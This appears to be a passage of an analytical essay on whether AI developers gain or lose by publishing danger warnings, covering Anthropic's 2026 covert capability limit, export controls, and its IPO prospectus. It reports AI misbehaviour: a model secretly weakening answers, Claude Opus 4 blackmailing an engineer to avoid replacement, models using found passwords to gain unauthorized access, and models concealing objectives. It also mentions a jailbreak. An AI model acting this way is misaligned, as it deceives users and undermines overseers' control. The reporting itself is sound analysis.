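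The angriest complaints were about a safeguard that customers could not see. Anthropic worried that its models could help other developers build powerful AI without comparable precautions, so it had Fable 5 give weakened answers, without telling users, when it detected requests about building advanced language models. Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page system card, and critics found it within hours of the launch.

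*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected reactions to the hidden limit. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called it "appalling" and anti-science. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would go on using its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs."

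The research platform alphaXiv complained that a scientist who gets a secretly weakened answer can't tell whether an experiment failed because the idea was wrong, the code was wrong, or Anthropic had interfered.

Anthropic apologized the next day, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and promised to make the limit visible. Fable 5 would still decline such requests or pass them to a weaker model, but the user would be told.

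The direct loss of business was probably tiny. Anthropic had estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, and 0.03 percent of $47 billion is about $14 million a year. The harm to Anthropic's reputation was much larger, because other customers could reasonably wonder whether Claude was holding back on their work too.

This case is unusual because much of the harm to Anthropic came from disclosing the limit. If the company had weakened the same answers without saying so in its system card, it would have avoided the complaints, at least until someone noticed. But the limit is also a poor example of sacrifice, because it hindered Anthropic's competitors and so may have benefited the company even while it annoyed some customers.

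#### Keeping customers' data

Anthropic began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to catch people trying to get around Fable 5's safeguards. It had previously promised some of those customers that it would keep none of their data. Anthropic acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that this change "carries real costs for us with customers".

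The cost is hard to estimate from revenue because too much else happened at the same time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45 percent in three months, which was slow by Anthropic's standards. He lists data retention among the reasons for the slower growth, along with customers' dislike of several Opus models, strong competition from OpenAI's Astra and possibly the summer season. If retention cost Anthropic even 1 percent of that quarter's revenue, the loss was about $168 million.

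Anthropic's later conduct suggests it took the problem seriously. In September it introduced a way to monitor business use without storing customers' data. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that by November business customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

#### OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI accepted similar drawbacks with its Astra model, also because of cyber risk. On September 1 it announced that Astra had reached the company's "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would get the model's strongest cyber abilities at first. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI also warned ordinary users that the safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow, pause or stop their work.

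Anthropic released updated models at about the same time and promoted them partly for having fewer such interruptions. It promised 85 percent fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, and about 60 percent fewer cyber interventions per session for some users. Anthropic would have had little reason to advertise these reductions if customers had welcomed the blocks as a sign of the models' power.

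A developer that published no danger findings and installed no safeguards would avoid all these complaints, but it would risk being the company whose model a criminal used. Rules such as California's and the European Union's also require some precautions, so a large developer could not avoid the whole burden by keeping quiet.

### The export controls of June 2026

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone, though its older models stayed available.

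The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the order probably relied on the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a license for a particular export. The department has often sent such letters to chip companies about specific customers in China. The article calls it unprecedented for a ban to cover every foreigner, including those already in the United States.

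The controls lasted 18 days. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to the public the next day.

#### What set off the order

Officials told Anthropic they had acted after learning of a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

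Anthropic argued that this was routine defensive work. In its tests, weaker models such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* that dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability a normal feature of any model built to write secure code.

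The White House disagreed. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic had "refused to fix" the jailbreak and that the problem would be easy to solve.

Anthropic's danger findings help explain why a jailbreak looked so serious, though they were not the immediate trigger. The company had said in April that a model of this class was too dangerous to sell generally, and in June that safeguards now made it acceptable. An official who believed both statements would worry about even a small hole in the safeguards. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus put the point harshly, writing that Anthropic "wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand," in a post quoted by Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

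The administration's quarrel with Anthropic over military use of Claude may also have led to the order, and several of Trump's advisers had publicly attacked the company. Dean Ball said he couldn't tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Anthropic found that other companies' models could do what the Amazon report described, so that capability doesn't explain why the government singled out Anthropic's models.

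OpenAI's case offers some evidence of how the government would have treated a company with a less famous warning. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI isn't silent about its models, since it publishes system cards too, but the request suggests that officials were worried about the capability and not only about Anthropic's publicity. The government also tests frontier models itself, so a developer could not be sure of hiding a dangerous skill by leaving it out of a report. Still, Anthropic's warnings, its politics or both may help explain why it got an order that took effect immediately, while OpenAI got a request.

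#### What the controls cost

Anthropic has not published a figure for lost sales. At an annualized revenue of $47 billion, it would take in about $2.4 billion in 19 days, so losing 1% of that would come to about $24 million. The loss was probably a small share of revenue. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, subscribers were not yet paying extra for it, and other customers could go back to Opus 4.8, although Anthropic charged half as much per token for that model.

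The larger risk was to Anthropic's planned share listing. The forecasting company FutureSearch reran its financial forecasts six days after the order. The table shows some results from its *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026).

| Forecast | Before the order | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue in May 2027 | $93 billion | $93 billion |
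| Market value 90 days after listing, middle estimate | $1.05 trillion | $1.09 trillion |
| Market value 90 days after listing, low estimate | $750 billion | $627 billion |
| Chance of listing before May 21, 2027 | 88% | 78% |

FutureSearch's low estimate, the value it thought Anthropic had a 90 percent chance of exceeding, fell by $123 billion. Its middle estimate rose because SpaceX's successful listing had raised expectations for other large technology companies. FutureSearch expected the order to matter mainly if the dispute lasted a long time. When the government lifted the controls, the low estimate recovered to about $720 billion. Anthropic priced its shares on November 18, a few weeks earlier than FutureSearch had predicted in June, so the feared delay didn't happen.

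These are one forecaster's estimates, not measured losses, but they show why an average can understate the cost of a warning. A developer might usually lose little money by publishing a danger finding but occasionally lose its best product. To use invented numbers, if a warning raised the yearly chance of such an order by 5 percentage points, and a long ban would cost $10 billion, the expected cost would be $500 million a year, even if no ban ever came. Investors have to make some estimate of this kind now that the government has used the power once.

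Anthropic also made concessions to get the controls lifted. It trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. It offered the government earlier access to new models, teams of its own staff to work on shared problems, and significant computing power for official tests. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that the letter lifting the controls cited such commitments, and that the Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose restrictions if Anthropic did not meet them.

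The order may have hurt competitors too. David Linthicum, a technology analyst who spoke to Roytburg, expected it to make OpenAI hesitate before releasing its next model. He also expected foreign customers to look for suppliers in their own countries. A warning can therefore also hurt companies that didn't issue it, as public dislike of AI does.

The dispute also gave Anthropic a reason to present Fable as ordinary. In its June statement, the company argued that Fable's risks were comparable to those of models already on sale, and that GPT-5.5 could do what had alarmed the government. But in its June 30 post, Anthropic also wrote that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws "more effectively than any other model". The statements are consistent because Fable has safeguards that Mythos lacks. This difference also let the company reassure officials about Fable while praising Mythos.

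### The cost of reporting misbehavior

Findings that a model misbehaves attract hardly any buyers, so publishing them should hurt developers more than publishing other danger findings. The best-known example is in Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. In a fictional office scenario, the model was given company emails showing that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It often tried to blackmail the engineer. Anthropic had built the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid replacement, but some headlines about the test did not make that clear.

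The story probably hurt Anthropic's image with some customers, but the company's sales grew so fast over the next year that outsiders could not see any effect. Many buyers probably reasoned that a staged scene about an affair had little to do with how the model would write their software.

Anthropic's blackmail test shows how publishing a finding can attach a general problem to one company. Anthropic soon reported that other developers' models also resorted to blackmail in similar scenarios. Those developers had not announced this about their own products and escaped most of the embarrassment, while many people still remember it as a story about Claude.

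Misbehavior outside a test, such as the break-ins to real computer systems that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026, is more damaging to a developer than misbehavior during one because someone may be harmed. A published finding could make a later lawsuit harder to defend, since it shows that the developer knew about a problem. But a court could also order a developer that published nothing to hand over its internal test results, and hidden warnings might look worse than published ones.

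The liability comes from what a model does, so leaving dangerous behavior out of a system card would not lower the cost of insuring against it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's warning to investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

A misbehavior report could also save a developer money. A customer who knows that a model sometimes submits forms without permission can require a person to approve each one. If that prevents one serious accident, the report may have been worth more to the developer than the sales it discouraged. This gives developers a reason to publish such findings that is unrelated to looking powerful.

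### Temporary costs as an investment

Critics can accept all these costs and still argue that the warnings benefited developers overall. On this view, the nine weeks when Mythos was not on general sale were part of what Gary Marcus calls "scare, hype, release." Marcus also found the timing of the release suspicious, because companies were just starting to limit their AI spending.

The example above put the forgone sales at $300 million, or 0.03 percent of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May. If the publicity made investors even slightly more willing to buy, it could have repaid that loss many times over. No outsider could detect a change that small in the valuation, so this version of the third premise is very hard to rule out.

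The argument that these costs are an investment is also very hard to confirm, because any expense can look like one to someone who assumes that the company is planning for the long term. The argument is more persuasive for costs that Anthropic chose and could end when it liked, such as the delay of Mythos, than for costs that others imposed. Anthropic objected to the export controls publicly, sent senior staff to Washington and made concessions to get its models back. A well-planned publicity campaign would not end with the government switching off the product, although a company can badly misjudge how an audience will react.

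Stratechery offers a subtler version that does not depend on a plan. The essay argues that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe in their safety policies, and that these policies repeatedly suit the business. Its main example is the data retention rule, which lets Anthropic keep customers' work for 30 days for safety reasons. That work is extremely valuable for training AI models, so the rule could bring a large commercial benefit. Anthropic promised not to train on the data, but the essay predicted that it eventually would unless enough customers left.

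Events since then have gone against that prediction. Anthropic let business customers keep their data on their own servers, which gives up much of the supposed benefit. It also made the limit on AI research visible within a day and narrowed its biology blocks within two months. In each case the company eased the burden on customers after they complained. It treated the restrictions as a business treats an expense it dislikes, and it would have had less reason to hurry if they had been winning it customers.

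Still, Anthropic tried to use customers' complaints in June about blocked requests as evidence that it was careful. In its statement on the export controls, it told the government that its safeguards were so strong that many users had complained about them.

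## What Anthropic told investors in its prospectus

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which is about 300 pages long. A company must file this form with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it first sells stock to the public. Most of it is a prospectus, a description of the business, its finances and its risks written for people who might buy shares. Critics who call danger warnings advertising often name investors as the audience, so the prospectus is a good test of their argument. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), published two days after Jacob Coxon's resignation in September, had raised the question of how the company's lawyers would describe the end of civilization as a risk to shareholders.

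### Liability for a prospectus

American companies that sell shares to the public have to describe the risks of the investment in disclosures called risk factors. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, contained an important falsehood or was misleading because it left something out. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Its directors, the executives who signed the statement and the banks that sold the shares are also liable, unless they can show that they checked it with reasonable care.

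Anthropic raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Buyers who sue can recover, at most, roughly the fall from the offering price. If the shares lost half their value because of something Anthropic had concealed, claims could reach about $40 billion. An extra page of warnings costs almost nothing, and a buyer who had read about a danger beforehand would find it hard to sue over it. Lawyers therefore tend to include every risk they can think of.

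Overstating a danger carries much less legal risk than understating it. If Anthropic turns out to be safer than it told investors, someone who paid $83 has lost nothing. A risk section is therefore a reasonable check on whether a company is hiding dangers, but a poor check on whether it is exaggerating them.

Companies have to be more careful when describing risks that have already occurred. In 2021 the federal appeals court that covers California let investors sue Alphabet over claims that it warned of possible security failures without disclosing one it already knew about. If a developer's models have broken into someone else's computers, its lawyers will want the prospectus to disclose the break-ins, not just the risk of them.

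In the part of a prospectus that describes the business, by contrast, a company explains why its shares are worth buying. Courts generally don't let investors sue over vague praise, such as a company's claim to be responsible, but specific claims have to be true. The rules also restrict how a company can promote an offering outside the prospectus. When Anthropic (2026) announced the filing on its website, it gave little more than the planned stock symbol, the legal notices and the banks' addresses.

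The length of the risk section therefore doesn't help test the criti-hype argument, since a company with cautious lawyers would also write a long one. If the argument is right, we would expect Anthropic to give danger a prominent place in its pitch and connect it with the strength of its models. We would also expect the company to be at least as alarming in front of investors as it is in public, because the alarm would be meant to impress investors.

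The State of AI, a website, had also expected the filing to be revealing because Anthropic's officers and directors would have to sign their names to what they believed. It argued in September that for five years the company had been able to discuss existential risk with unusually little consequence, and that doing so had set its products apart from others. Statements in a signed prospectus can carry a penalty, but mainly for saying too little, so signing discouraged Anthropic from denying the danger but not from sounding alarmed.

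### The risk factors

*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, compares the prospectus's risk section with those in other technology companies' filings. Anthropic's has 69,800 words, while Meta's had 15,600. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400, so a company can write a very long risk section without warning that its product might end humanity. Much of Anthropic's section covers ordinary business problems. For example, the company has committed to spend about $750 billion on computing, and some of its contracts require minimum payments even if customers use Claude less.

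The warnings about catastrophe are unusual. Nolan reported that Anthropic told investors advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. Anthropic also warned that increasingly autonomous systems could do large-scale harm without human involvement, and that misuse of AI in biology could do even more harm than the cyberattacks criminals have already carried out with it.

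Anthropic was more specific about misbehavior, saying that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

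Anthropic also wrote that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Few customers would find that attractive, so it deserves some weight as a statement against interest, but less than it would outside a prospectus, because leaving it out could have exposed the company to lawsuits.

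In one risk factor that is closer to a boast, Anthropic said that misaligned models could damage its own work because they "write a large and growing share of our code and increasingly perform our research". The danger comes from how useful the models are. Investors learn that Anthropic trusts Claude with its most valuable work, and they may be more impressed than worried. The warning still belongs in a risk section because a company that relies so heavily on its own product has a real problem if the product fails.

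Anthropic also described how its opinions might harm its business. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) collects the main passages from reports in Politico and Axios. The company wrote that its public positions, policy work and executives' remarks had attracted criticism from influential politicians, and that it might face investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government contracts or trouble getting visas for its staff. It listed open disputes with Washington, including the Pentagon's supply-chain designation, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and the possible return of export controls. It still expects to keep speaking out on AI policy.

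Anthropic told investors that its stance on safety could hurt the business, but it did not quantify the harm or weigh it against any gains. This is the closest thing on record to the company's own view of the third premise, that warnings help a developer more than they hurt it. Lawyers would have wanted this disclosure even if managers privately thought the publicity outweighed the harm.

### Harm to people and harm to shareholders

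A prospectus discusses danger to the public mainly where that danger could cost shareholders money. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026) describes the filing as pairing possible harm to people with costs to the company. One example is the warning that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe, since the company might have to pay what they don't cover.

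Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the company wrote much about risks to investors and little about risks to everyone else. He proposes a second kind of prospectus for the public. His complaint is partly about prospectuses in general, since American law doesn't require a company to explain what it might do to people who don't own its shares. This focus on shareholders also makes extinction an awkward risk factor, because they would lose everything but nobody would be left to sue.

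### Safety as a reason to buy

On the first page of its prospectus, Anthropic describes itself as a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of other people the company affects. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally choose a majority of the board, but the founders hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters.

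The prospectus cover presents safety as a fact about who controls the company rather than as a reason to use Claude. This fits Richard Seymour's version of the criti-hype argument, in which danger makes a company look like the right owner of a powerful technology. It offers little support for the version in which danger makes a model look like a better product.

Elsewhere, according to Mills, Anthropic acknowledged that its success depends in large part on developing the best frontier models, and that their abilities might advance faster than the safety measures for them. It also presented safety as something that could lose it customers. Anthropic warned that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the courts decide, and that customers might delay purchases, buy elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. Mowshowitz notes that it discussed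 the problems caused by its rule of keeping customers' data, which it had introduced as a safeguard. A risk section is bound to emphasize the drawbacks of any policy, so these passages don't show that Anthropic thinks safety loses more customers than it attracts.

Investors also have fair notice from the company's legal form that it may give up some profit. But Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On his reading, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. He describes its core business plan as recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to build better AI, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

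That plan is a much better candidate for hype than the extinction warning. Anthropic is telling investors that its product may soon improve itself, which would be extremely valuable if true. Self-improvement is also one of the developments that safety researchers fear most, but Anthropic could present it to investors as a business opportunity without frightening anyone.

### Extreme warnings or understated ones

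Mills called these the wildest risk factors in the history of share offerings, and Nolan used almost the same words. Mowshowitz concluded nearly the opposite, that Anthropic was playing down the danger quite a lot. He found that the prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treated most alignment failures as routine technical problems. He thought the company wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible.

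The two readings are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. Mills and Nolan compare Anthropic with other companies going public, hardly any of which have reason to mention human extinction. Mowshowitz compares the filing with what people at Anthropic say elsewhere. He also takes the risk of extinction very seriously, so he would probably find any lawyer's wording too mild. Reporters, meanwhile, were looking for the most startling lines in a third of a very long document.

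Comparing the prospectus with Anthropic's other statements is a more useful test of the criti-hype argument, because the company is the same but the audience is different.

| Subject | Outside the prospectus | In the prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Dario Amodei puts the chance at 10 to 25 percent; Evan Hubinger says more than 10 percent within a decade | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
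| Alignment | Hubinger says there is no plan yet for superintelligence | Anthropic's ability to measure alignment may decline |
| Blackmail | Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail an engineer in a staged test | AI models in general, including Anthropic's, have behaved in ways resembling blackmail |
| Slowing down | Amodei calls on the industry to improve models more slowly | Anthropic won't do this alone, on Mowshowitz's reading |

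In each row, the wording for investors is vaguer, milder or more focused on the industry as a whole. None of the passages that Mills and Nolan quote includes a probability. Amodei's estimate would stand out to someone deciding whether to buy shares, so if the company believed that such numbers attract investors, it had good reason to include one in the prospectus.

The milder wording has other possible explanations. Hubinger was giving his own opinion on social media, while a prospectus has to represent the whole company. People harmed by a model could also cite a stated probability in a later lawsuit as evidence of how much danger the company had expected. And investors had already heard the stronger warning in September, so Anthropic could have profited from the alarm without repeating it.

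That last explanation supports only part of the argument. If it is right, the warnings may still have a promotional effect, but Anthropic does not aim its extinction warnings at investors as a sales pitch. The company and its bankers seem to have thought that more alarm would put investors off, or at least would not bring in more money. The filing is weaker evidence about findings of dangerous capabilities, such as the Mythos exploits, because a company could use them to win security customers while keeping its language to shareholders calm.

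### How the shares sold

Anthropic's offering was the largest in history, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. The shares opened on the Nasdaq on November 19 at $111.50, 34 percent above the $83 offering price, and briefly reached $114.99, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion. On the same number of shares, the offering price implies a value of more than $1.4 trillion, compared with $965 billion in May. The shares closed their first day at just over $97, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*.

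The early gains didn't last. On the second day the shares fell more than 10 percent in a wider sell-off of AI companies (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*). On November 24 they dropped as low as $75.61 and closed at $81.91, below the offering price (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). By December 4 they had recovered to $91.88 after rising 11 percent in one day (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*).

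Investors put up a record sum despite 94 pages of risk factors. That counts against the view that warnings of catastrophe are ruinous for a company that needs money, but it doesn't show that the warnings attracted anyone. Nobody knows what the shares would have sold for if the prospectus had contained milder warnings. An event study can't help much yet either, because the shares have traded for only a few weeks, and those weeks were unusually bad for AI companies in general.

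The limited evidence about investors' reasoning concerns revenue and profitability. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic fell by about 4 percent in prediction markets on the news of its third-quarter revenue, which had grown more slowly than before. One observer told CBS News that the first-day volatility was unsurprising, given the company's potential and how widely opinions differed on how profitable it would be.

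OpenAI's prospectus would make a useful comparison, but outsiders can't yet see how it describes the dangers of the company's models. OpenAI submitted a draft to the SEC confidentially in June, as the rules allow, according to Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. On September 12, four days after Coxon's resignation, Sam Altman said OpenAI would delay its offering, citing concerns about AI safety, as Berkowitz and Phifer (2026) reported in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*. He called it an "ill-advised moment to go public", and the offering moved to 2027, according to Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*.

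Altman may have had other reasons to wait, and staying private also delays the point at which a company's directors must sign a list of risks. But talk of extinction was more prominent that week than ever before, so his decision to wait would be surprising if such talk made AI shares easier to sell.
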